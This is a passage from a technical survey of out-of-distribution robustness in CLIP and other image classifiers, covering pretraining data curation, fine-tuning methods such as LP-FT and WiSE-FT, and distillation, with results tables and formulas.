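The two models are within a point of each other on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. LAION's model is 7.1 points better on sketches, and OpenAI's is 9.8 points better on ImageNet-A. Because these differences go in opposite directions, the number of training images cannot explain them.

### Removing pictures that resemble the tests

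A model trained on web images may have seen pictures very similar to those in the test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near duplicates of 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP classified 69% of the duplicated sketches correctly, compared with 35% of sketches with no close match.

To test how much this matters, they made LAION no more similar to the tests than ImageNet is. They measured the similarity s of two pictures by the cosine between their CLIP vectors. For each test picture t, they found its closest match in ImageNet and removed every LAION picture x that was closer:

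$$s(t,x)>\max_{z\in\mathrm{ImageNet}}s(t,z).$$

Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a violin sketch has a similarity of 0.6 to it. Every LAION picture with a higher similarity to that sketch is then removed, including other violin sketches, but many sketches of different objects remain.

The starting set combined about 200 million deduplicated LAION images with ImageNet's training images. The team trained a new CLIP ViT-B/32 on each reduced version of this set.

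| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 59.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 69.4 |
| Too similar to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 59.6 | 46.9 | 69.5 |
| Too similar to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 58.6 | 44.1 | 67.9 |

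Removing the pictures most similar to ImageNet-Sketch from the pretraining data lowered CLIP's accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, to 44.8%. The ImageNet baseline predicts roughly 14% for a model with the same clean accuracy, so about 30 points of effective robustness remained. Close matches in the pretraining data therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

### Removing drawings and paintings altogether

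The reduced sets still contained many drawings, so Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, tried to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION pictures as natural (with realistic fine texture), renditions (with simplified or flat texture, such as sketches and paintings) or ambiguous. They then trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, tuning them to about 98% precision for both natural pictures and renditions.

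At this strict setting, at least 7.9% of the 200 million LAION pictures were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. The earlier experiment had removed pictures similar to those in any of the six tests, but at least 6.4% of the remaining pictures, or about 12 million, were still renditions. That experiment had therefore tested the effect of close matches but not of familiarity with the style.

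CLIP trained on LAION-Natural, the new natural-only set of 57 million pictures, did noticeably worse on renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that training pictures in the same style as the test pictures explain a significant part of CLIP's performance. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues quote the Mayilvahanan group's finding that generalization fell to levels similar to those of ImageNet-trained models in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025).

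This is strong evidence that CLIP needs renditions in its training data, though the filtering changed more than the style of the images. A looser setting of the classifiers suggests that about 121 million of the LAION pictures were natural, and that the strict filter therefore discarded more than half of them. The remaining photographs could be less varied than those in the full set. Training on fewer pictures would also lower accuracy, so a fair comparison has to account for clean accuracy.

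Kempf and colleagues tested whether a model must be trained on the test style itself or whether other styles are enough. They trained CLIP models on ImageNet-Captions plus pictures from DomainNet, which has the same classes in several styles. The training sets were similar in size. The table gives accuracy on sketches from a fixed group of classes. Every training set included photographs of these classes, but only the last included sketches of them.

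| Added to natural photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5 |
| Sketches of DomainNet's other classes | 19.2 |
| Sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 27.1 |
| Clipart, paintings and other styles, but no sketches | 30.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of DomainNet's other classes | 28.1 |
| Other styles and sketches of classes outside DomainNet | 36.9 |
| Other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3 |

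Adding other styles raised accuracy by 10.6 points, even with no DomainNet sketches in the training data. The model could therefore apply some of what it learned from paintings and clipart to a new style. Its accuracy was still 14.2 points below that of the model trained on sketches of the tested classes.

Sketches of DomainNet's other classes did not help. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If all the training sketches come from certain classes, the sketch style becomes a clue for those classes. The model can still choose them at test time, so the clue leads to mistakes. Sketches of classes that were not possible answers in the test avoided this problem and improved accuracy by about 7 to 8 points.

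Even models trained on all the other styles failed on Quickdraw, a set of very simple doodles. Kempf and colleagues found that the networks processed doodles and other pictures through largely separate internal features, which would prevent what they learned about one from helping with the other.

### A ResNet-50 trained on 2.4 million pictures

If the choice of images matters most, a small, varied dataset might be enough to make a model robust. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) tested this on 100 ImageNet classes in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*. They built the JANuS dataset from ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC images of those classes, and trained a standard ResNet-50 classifier on different subsets of it. They report that the version trained on 2.4 million images was comparable in accuracy and robustness to OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on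 400 million.

They measure robustness by average accuracy on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, not by effective robustness. All scores in the table are for the 100-class task.

| Training data for ResNet-50 | Approximate number of pictures | Clean accuracy (%) | Average under four shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures of the 100 classes | 120,000 | 87.0 | 42.4 |
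| With OpenImages | 240,000 | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| With LAION | 480,000 | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| JANuS | 1.2 million | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| JANuS with more YFCC | 2.4 million | 92.7 | 70.2 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 1.2 million | 95.6 | 50.5 |
| ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 14 million | 93.9 | 53.8 |

The JANuS model trained on 1.2 million images was 15 points more accurate under shift than the model trained on all of ImageNet, although its clean accuracy was almost 5 points lower. Training on ImageNet-21k, which has more than ten times as many images, still fell far short of JANuS under shift, so the source of the images clearly matters here.

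However, the comparison with CLIP makes the amount of data needed seem smaller than it is. The 2.4 million images cover only 100 classes, or about 24,000 images per class, compared with roughly 1,300 in ImageNet. CLIP's 400 million images cover a far wider range of subjects and prepare it for tasks that the small classifier cannot do. The result is most relevant for recognizing a short, fixed list of objects.

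Feuer and colleagues also trained CLIP-style models on the same data as classifiers. The CLIP-style models did about as well as the classifiers on the smaller sets, but the classifiers were more robust from about 480,000 images upwards. Kempf and colleagues instead found that CLIP was consistently more robust than a supervised classifier trained on the same mixture of styles. These results and Fang and colleagues' finding of no difference leave the effect of captions unsettled. It probably depends on the labels, the classes and the amount of data.

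A ViT-S/16 did worse than the ResNet-50 on every subset of JANuS. Trained on 2.4 million images, it averaged 57.6% accuracy under distribution shift, 12.6 points below the ResNet-50. A small but varied dataset may therefore not suit every architecture.

### Which failures pretraining can fix

Pretraining on more varied data helps with some shifts much more than with others. In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) fitted a baseline to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet, then tested 55 pretrained models after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Some had substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-Sketch, but none exceeded 1.80 points on ImageNetV2, even though the largest model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on 2 billion image-text pairs.

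This result is compatible with zero-shot CLIP's smaller accuracy loss on ImageNetV2. These 55 models had all trained on ImageNet before the test, and that training can remove much of CLIP's zero-shot robustness.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish two reasons a model can fail under distribution shift. The first is that it has to extrapolate to conditions it has never seen, as when a model trained only on daytime photographs is tested at night. The second is that it relies on a misleading cue, which can cause failures even when the test contains nothing new. For example, if 90% of cats in the training pictures are indoors and 90% of dogs are outdoors, the model may use the background to tell them apart, and then fail when most test pictures show cats outdoors and dogs indoors.

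A simple linear model explains why pretraining could help with the first failure but not the second. It classifies an input x with weights w, and fine-tuning minimizes the logistic loss

$$L(w)=\sum_{(x,y)}\log\big(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x}\big),$$

where y is +1 or −1. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a combination of the training inputs. If those inputs never vary in some direction, training never changes the weights in that direction. The final weights are therefore

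$$\hat w=w^{*}+\mathrm{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\mathrm{init}} .$$

Here w* depends only on the fine-tuning data. The second term is the part of the initial weights that lies outside W, the space spanned by the fine-tuning inputs.

Suppose the fine-tuning pictures were all taken in daytime, and one input feature records darkness and is zero in all of them. Fine-tuning cannot change that feature's weight, so the model's response to darkness still comes from pretraining. The indoor or outdoor setting does vary during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning data completely determine its weight, and pretraining cannot correct the bias in that weight, at least in this model.

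Real networks are more complicated, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ViT-B/32 models on artificial shifts. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness when the test pictures had a new tint or were upside down. It gave almost none when a tint matched the class in training but not in testing, or when only the frequencies of the classes changed. They then divided ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R into pictures that looked like ImageNet's and pictures that did not. Pretraining again seemed to give more effective robustness on the pictures that did not.

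Fixing a bias requires better fine-tuning data or a training method designed to correct it. In a test of recognizing hair colour in photographs of celebrities, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 64 carefully balanced examples was more robust than one fine-tuned on the entire biased dataset. Pretraining supplied the general knowledge, so the small dataset mainly had to avoid teaching the wrong cue.

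Which properties of pretraining data are useful also depends on the task. In *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) pretrained ordinary classifiers on parts of ImageNet or iNaturalist, a set of wildlife pictures. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on 129,000 pictures from iWildCam and tested them on new camera locations.

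The number of pretraining images mattered most. Effective robustness improved noticeably with 25,000 images, while 5,000 gave roughly the same robustness as training from scratch. With the total fixed, it made no difference whether the images came from many classes or from fewer classes with more images each. Pretraining on ImageNet's inanimate objects gave about the same robustness as pretraining on its animals.

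These results do not contradict the CLIP experiments. Moving a wildlife camera changes the background and viewpoint, which already vary in ordinary photographs, but it does not change the style. In contrast, a collection of photographs contains almost no renditions, however many classes it covers. Ramanujan and colleagues also studied fine-tuned models, while most of the CLIP experiments used zero-shot classification.

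### Dataset size, model size and curation

Choosing images carefully can make up for having fewer of them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues selected the 100 million LAION images most similar to six ImageNet test sets. CLIP trained on this selection roughly matched a model trained on 200 million. But they used the test images to choose the training images, so the result does not show that selecting images this way would work equally well for an unknown shift.

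Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared dataset size and curation across 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They tested the models on six kinds of altered image: random colour changes, two kinds of geometric mask, added objects, ImageNet-C corruptions and ImageNet-R renditions. They call all of these "attacks", but the results concern corruptions and style changes more than adversarial robustness in the usual sense.

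They measured the attack success rate (ASR), the share of originally correct answers that become wrong. If a model gets 80 pictures right and misclassifies 20 of those after the change, its ASR is 25%. A lower ASR is better. ImageNet-R has no matching original photographs, so they estimated the ASR for it from the accuracy on a similar clean set.

Averaged over the six kinds of change, ASR fell by 3.16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training pictures. It fell by 13.39 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Larger models usually learn from larger datasets, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

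$$\mathrm{ASR}=137.67-0.46\log_{10}(\text{pictures})-12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

After controlling for model size, a tenfold increase in pretraining images lowered ASR by less than half a point. Going from 1.2 million images to 22 billion would lower it by only about 2 points.

DINOv2 is their main evidence for curation. Its largest version, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest ASR, 10.3%. Two large SigLIP models, which are similar to CLIP, nearly matched it after training on about 155 times as many images.

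The formula predicts an ASR of about 20% for the largest DINOv2, so this model did 10 points better than its size and amount of data suggest. But a large Swin V2, trained on the ordinary ImageNet-21k and ImageNet sets instead of DINOv2's curated data, beat its prediction by even more, with an ASR of 16.8% against a predicted 30% or so. Architecture, training method or image size could therefore produce an advantage as large as the one that Zimmerli and colleagues credit to curation.

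The Swin V2 and large SigLIP models used images 384 pixels wide, while several others used 224. Most CLIP models classified images zero-shot, whereas many of the rest had trained on ImageNet's labels. Because of these differences, a formula fitted to 36 such models describes them but cannot isolate the effect of adding data. When Zimmerli and colleagues compared CLIP models with the same architecture, those trained on larger datasets were almost always more robust.

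## Fine-tuning CLIP for higher ImageNet accuracy

One of OpenAI's strongest CLIP models, a ViT-L/14 that takes 336-pixel images, classifies 76.6% of ImageNet's test images correctly without training on ImageNet. Fine-tuning all its weights on ImageNet raises this to 86.2% but lowers its average accuracy on five test sets with natural distribution shifts from 73.4% to 68.6%. Clean accuracy therefore rises and robustness falls with no change in architecture or pretraining data. Averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning gives a model that is more accurate than either on all six test sets.

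### What fitting to ImageNet does to each shift

Linear probing trains only the output layer, which turns an image's vector into class scores, while full fine-tuning trains every weight. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (OpenAI, 2021) reported results for linear probing. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) repeated linear probing and added full fine-tuning. All figures in the table are accuracies in percent.

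| Version of CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Average of five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, OpenAI | 76.2 | 70.1 | 88.9 | 60.2 | 70.0 | 77.2 | 73.3 |
| Linear probing, OpenAI | 85.4 | 75.9 | 84.2 | 57.4 | 66.2 | 75.3 | 71.8 |
| Zero-shot, Wortsman and colleagues | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 60.9 | 69.1 | 77.7 | 73.4 |
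| Linear probing, Wortsman and colleagues | 85.2 | 75.8 | 85.3 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 76.1 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning, Wortsman and colleagues | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 57.9 | 63.3 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

Linear probing produced most of the ImageNet gain and lowered accuracy under distribution shift by about a point. Full fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by one more point and lowered accuracy under shift by another four, with the largest losses on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

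Fine-tuning removed all of CLIP's effective robustness on ImageNetV2, even though it raised accuracy there by 6.3 points. A model that gains 9.6 points on ImageNet should gain more than that on ImageNetV2. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives the ImageNetV2 baseline a slope of 0.9225 and an intercept of −0.4896 on the logit scale. This line predicts 64.7% for the zero-shot model, which scored 70.5%, so its effective robustness is 5.8 points. For the fully fine-tuned model, the line predicts 76.9%, and the model scored 76.8%.

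### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch of fine-tuning. Most of their models were BiT ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, ImageNet-21k or JFT. Effective robustness rose, peaked in the middle of training and then declined. Networks that started from random weights never had much of it. The early rise probably occurs because the new output layer has to learn the classes before the model can do well on any test. Zero-shot CLIP already has a working classifier, so it starts with high effective robustness.

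Effective robustness peaked higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining sets. How much remained at the end of fine-tuning depended on the distribution shift. One BiT model pretrained on JFT finished with no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 but kept some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

At their peak, these models also made unusual mistakes. Every ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison misclassified the same 4.8% of the test images. The best BiT model got 10% of those right, or 237 images, and zero-shot CLIP got about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues looked through the 237 images and found no pattern.

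Forgetting the pretraining data does not seem to explain why the model loses robustness during fine-tuning. Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the model retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Keeping the original class labels did not help either, nor did changing the order of easy and hard examples.

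### How a new output layer can distort good features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation based on the output layer. Fine-tuning usually starts with random weights in that layer, so the model's early predictions are badly wrong. Gradient descent corrects them partly by changing the pretrained layers underneath.

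They analyse a network with two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx, where B turns the input into features and v is the output layer. For one training example with target y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

$$\nabla_B\,(v^{\top}Bx-y)^2=2\,(v^{\top}Bx-y)\,v\,x^{\top}.$$

The factor in brackets is the error, so an output layer that makes large errors can cause large changes to B. The factor xᵀ limits those changes to directions that occur in the training inputs. If no training input varies in some direction, fine-tuning doesn't change the pretrained features for that direction.

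A simple example shows why this is harmful. Suppose the correct answer is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, but x₂ is zero in all the fine-tuning data. Pretraining has found the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the output layer only needs to multiply it by 2. Linear probing learns this multiplier from x₁, so its predictions are also correct when x₂ is not zero.

Full fine-tuning from an output weight of 0.5 changes both layers at once. With small steps, the output weight ends at about 1.29 and the feature becomes 1.55x₁ + x₂. The prediction is then 2x₁ + 1.29x₂, which is correct on the fine-tuning data but wrong whenever x₂ is nonzero.

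The model keeps its pretrained feature for x₂, just as Cohen-Wang and colleagues' linear model kept its pretrained weights in unseen directions. But the output layer has adapted to the altered feature for x₁ and gives x₂ too little weight.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, with perfect pretrained features and some mild conditions, linear probing makes no error under shift, while fine-tuning from a random output layer makes some error throughout training. Stopping early therefore cannot solve the problem in this model. Real networks behaved similarly. Even when the team chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test images, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy under shift, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

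### Training the output layer first

The remedy, called LP-FT, is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune the whole model. Fine-tuning then starts from an output layer with small errors, so it changes the pretrained features less. In the invented example, the output weight would start at 2 and the error would be zero, so fine-tuning would change nothing.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on six datasets with ten shifts. They used a CLIP ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and ResNet-50s for the rest. The last column of the table averages ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A, and its LP-FT figure is derived from the ten-shift average.

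| Method | Clean accuracy, six datasets (%) | Accuracy under ten shifts (%) | ImageNet (%) | Four ImageNet shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 81.7 | 48.1 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 58.1 |
| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 81.7 | about 60.6 |

On ImageNet, LP-FT matched the clean accuracy of full fine-tuning and was about 12 points more accurate under distribution shift, with the same amount of computation.

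The team also measured how far a ResNet-50's features moved on a dataset of animal pictures. Full fine-tuning moved them by 0.0188 on average for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. LP-FT moved both about 20 times less. The theory predicts more movement for familiar animals, but the difference is only about 13%, so real pictures do not divide neatly into directions that change and ones that stay fixed.

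A random output layer also cannot be the whole cause of CLIP's drop in accuracy under distribution shift. When Wortsman and colleagues started full fine-tuning from CLIP's zero-shot classifier instead, their ViT-B/16 reached 81.3% on ImageNet and averaged 54.9% on the same four shifts. That average is well above the 48.1% with a random output layer but still below the zero-shot model's 59.4%.

Linear probing is better than full fine-tuning only when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. With features from an older pretraining method, full fine-tuning scored 71% on unfamiliar animals and linear probing 66%. On CIFAR-10.1, a new test set very similar to CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning scored 92.3% and linear probing 82.7%.

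*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) provides stronger evidence against linear probing. It compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains, such as photographs and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest robustness to distribution shift (61%), and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). Weaker pretrained features could explain the reversal, but the comparison does not establish that. Freezing the pretrained layers is therefore not a reliable way to protect robustness on every task.

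### Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights

Wortsman and colleagues keep the fine-tuned model but move it part of the way back. Their method, WiSE-FT, takes the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁ and averages each pair of corresponding numbers:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1 .$$

The result is one ordinary network, so it takes no more compute to run than the original. The table shows results for the ViT-L/14 from the zero-shot model (α = 0) to the fully fine-tuned one (α = 1). The zero-shot average here is 0.1 points lower than the one above because the ObjectNet result differs slightly.

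| α | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average of five shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 77.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 89.9 | 79.8 | 75.5 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 78.3 | 90.3 | 81.0 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 79.5 | 89.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 87.0 | 76.5 | 74.9 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 85.1 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 76.8 | 79.8 | 65.4 | 68.6 |

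On a plot of accuracy under shift against clean accuracy, these points form an arch. Both accuracies rise at first as the points move away from the zero-shot model. Accuracy under shift peaks at α = 0.35, and clean accuracy peaks between 0.6 and 0.7. Beyond that, both fall. At α = 0.8, the model matches zero-shot CLIP's average accuracy under shift and is 10.3 points more accurate on ImageNet.

Choosing α by ImageNet accuracy alone would lose between 1.4 and 2.5 points under shift compared with the best value. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. On ImageNetV2, this equal average still has about 1.8 points of effective robustness relative to the baseline used above.

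Ordinary training settings are much harder to choose well. For a ViT-B/16 trained for ten epochs, changing the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ changed ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points but accuracy under shift by up to 8 points, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect from clean accuracy alone. Andreassen and colleagues found that the learning rate made little difference to effective robustness, but they studied mainly BiTs and a different set of shifts.

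Averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models also helps beyond ImageNet. On wildlife photographs from new cameras, zero-shot CLIP had an F1 score of only 15.5, a measure that accounts for both missed animals and false identifications. Fine-tuning raised the score to 39.9, and an equal average of the two models raised it to 46.1, so including even a weak zero-shot model can help. But on single frames from YTBB-Robust, the equal average scored 89.7%, far above the fine-tuned model's 66.5% but below zero-shot CLIP's 95.8%.

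### Why averaging works, and when it fails

Weight averaging is easiest to explain when only the output layer has changed. The class scores then depend linearly on the weights, so averaging the two models' weights gives exactly the same scores as averaging their outputs. This helps if the models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is more often right.

Suppose the zero-shot model puts the correct class for a sketch 3 points ahead of a wrong one, and the fine-tuned model puts the wrong class 1 point ahead. In an equal average of the two models, the correct class leads by 1 point. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot CLIP model had larger leads under shift, while the fine-tuned model had larger leads on ImageNet. When the two disagreed, the zero-shot model's answer prevailed more often on every shift except ImageNetV2, which closely resembles ImageNet.

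This argument does not directly cover full fine-tuning, because a deep network's output is not linear in all its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights typically gives a model no better than guessing, since units in the same position can have completely different functions. Fine-tuning starts from the zero-shot weights and apparently stays close enough to them that accuracy remains high along the straight line between the old and new weights. Wortsman and colleagues relate this to earlier experiments with networks that share part of their training, but they do not explain why accuracy under distribution shift behaves as it does.

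WiSE-FT in its original form also needs a pretrained model that can already classify the target images, and an equal average is not always best. The next table includes three other models with zero-shot classifiers. ALIGN and BASIC-L are Google models trained, like CLIP, on images and text, while the ViT-H/14 was trained on JFT's labels.

| Model | ImageNet, fine-tuned (%) | ImageNet, equal average (%) | Five shifts, zero-shot (%) | Five shifts, fine-tuned (%) | Five shifts, equal average (%) |
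|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 81.3 | 81.7 | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| ALIGN | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| JFT ViT-H/14 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |
| BASIC-L | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 |

For ALIGN and the JFT model, the equal average lowered clean accuracy by about two points. With α = 0.8, the JFT model stayed within 0.2 points of its fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy and still gained 2.2 points under shift. BASIC-L's zero-shot model was so accurate under shift that the equal average did slightly worse there, and a smaller α would have been better.

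### A penalty on complicated outputs

A recent method changes the fine-tuning itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, start from the idea that networks generalize better when they learn simpler functions. They measure simplicity by blending two training images x₁ and x₂ in different proportions, x(t) = tx₁ + (1 − t)x₂, and fitting a polynomial to the model's outputs as t goes from 0 to 1:

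$$P(t)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}c_k\,T_k(2t-1),\qquad \mathrm{ED}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}k\,|c_k| .$$

T_k is a Chebyshev polynomial, a standard curve of degree k that oscillates more as k grows. ED, the "effective degree", is 0.5 for an output that changes in a straight line with a coefficient of 0.5. Adding a fifth-degree term with a coefficient of 0.1 doubles the ED to 1.0. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of the average ED over many pairs of images. For classification, the method replaces the outputs at the two ends of each line with the true labels, so that it does not penalize the model for distinguishing between classes.

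Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with and without the penalty. The table also includes zero-shot scores, taken from Wortsman and colleagues for the B/16 and from *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) for the B/32.

| Model | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | Average (%) |
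|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B/16, zero-shot | 61.9 | 77.6 | 48.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 | 58.1 |
| B/16, plain fine-tuning | 70.9 | 65.3 | 45.5 | 50.1 | 36.6 | 53.7 |
| B/16, with penalty | 72.0 | 66.3 | 47.5 | 50.8 | 39.8 | 55.3 |
| B/32, zero-shot | 55.9 | 69.3 | 42.3 | 44.5 | 31.4 | 48.7 |
| B/32, plain fine-tuning | 64.2 | 56.8 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 20.5 | 44.0 |
| B/32, with penalty | 65.4 | 58.3 | 40.5 | 40.4 | 22.0 | 45.3 |

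The penalty improved both models on all five shifts, and by more than the variation between training runs. It also raised the B/16's ImageNet accuracy from 81.35% to 82.19%. That increase is enough to explain the gain on ImageNetV2, where the baseline predicts a rise of 1.1 points and the actual rise was 1.15. The gains of 3.2 points on ImageNet-A and 2.1 on sketches are more promising.

Still, the penalty recovered only about a third of the average accuracy that the B/16 lost in fine-tuning. Equal weight averaging raised the same architecture to 63.0%, well above its zero-shot score. When Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by averaging their fine-tuned models with zero-shot CLIP, the models trained with the penalty had a better combination of clean and shifted accuracy at every α than those trained without it.

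They acknowledge that preferring simple functions can backfire when the simplest cue is misleading. A background that usually matches the class could be such a cue.

### Fine-tuning with few labelled images

All the ImageNet fine-tuning above used hundreds of labelled images per class. Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 images per class. The equal average raised accuracy from 68.3% to 72.4% on ImageNet, from 77.6% to 78.5% on renditions and from 48.2% to 49.7% on sketches. In a separate test that trained only the output layer, the best α depended on the number of images. With one image per class, the zero-shot model beat the trained classifier, so a small α worked best.

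Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested the advice more widely. They used 1 to 13 images per class from ImageNet, about 1,400 to 26,000 wildlife photographs from iWildCam, and 3,000 to 30,000 tissue images from Camelyon. Following Taori and colleagues, they counted a method as an improvement only if its effective robustness and relative robustness were both positive.

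LP-FT and several other methods often failed this test outside ImageNet. On Camelyon, they often helped with the full training set of about 302,000 images, but with roughly 3,000 or 15,000 images, only WiSE-FT applied to CLIP did. On iWildCam, only WiSE-FT significantly improved CLIP's robustness, and it did so with both small and full training sets. It was less reliable for a ViT pretrained on ImageNet without labels. That model has no zero-shot classifier, so Singh and colleagues averaged its linear-probing and LP-FT weights instead.

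The Camelyon results need some caution because effective robustness depends on predicting accuracy at new hospitals from clean accuracy, and that prediction is poor. But CLIP also had lower accuracy than a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet with DINO, a method that needs no labels. With few labels for the new task, the DINO model was more accurate than CLIP's ViT-B/16 on both familiar and shifted images from iWildCam and Camelyon. For wildlife and tissue images, the choice of pretrained model can therefore matter as much as the fine-tuning method.

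## Distillation from large teachers into small models

The most robust pretrained models are often too large to run on a phone or camera. Distilling them into small student models may preserve some of their robustness. In most of the experiments below, students did better under distribution shift than the same models trained without a teacher. The gain depended on what the student copied and how long it trained. A teacher helped little when the training data contained a misleading cue.

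### Copying outputs, features or attention maps

The oldest form of distillation copies outputs. A classifier gives each class a score z, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation divides the scores by a temperature T first:

$$p_k(T)=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j\exp(z_j/T)} .$$

Suppose a teacher scores a picture 5 for Norwich terrier, 3 for Norfolk terrier and 0 for radiator, and there are no other classes. At T = 1 the probabilities are 88%, 12% and less than 1%. At T = 4 they are 53%, 32% and 15%. The correct label only identifies the picture as a Norwich terrier, while the softened probabilities also show the student that it looks much more like a Norfolk terrier than like a radiator.

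The student learns from the labels and the teacher together. In the form used by Marrie, Arbel and Mairal (2024), in *On Good Practices for Task-Specific Distillation of Large Pretrained Visual Models*, the loss is a weighted sum,

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_s(1)\big)+\alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t(T)\,\|\,p_s(T)\big),$$

where CE is the usual classification loss for the label y, p_s and p_t are the student's and teacher's probabilities, and α sets the teacher's influence. A high temperature weakens the training signal, and the factor T² makes up for that. This loss uses only the two models' outputs, so the teacher can be a transformer and the student a convolutional network.

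Feature distillation instead trains the student's internal vectors to resemble the teacher's, for example by minimizing the squared distance ‖h_s − h_t‖². It needs no class labels, so it also works with teachers that were not trained to classify.

A third option, for transformers, copies only the attention maps. An attention map A holds the weights with which each patch draws on every other patch. The loss compares the student's map with the teacher's in each layer and each head (one of several attention maps that a layer computes in parallel):

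$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{att}}=\sum_{\text{layers, heads}}\mathrm{KL}\big(A_t\,\|\,A_s\big).$$

In attention transfer, the student learns from the teacher where each patch gets its information, but learns how to use that information through its own training. An older method for convolutional networks, also called attention transfer, instead copies where the teacher's activations are large.

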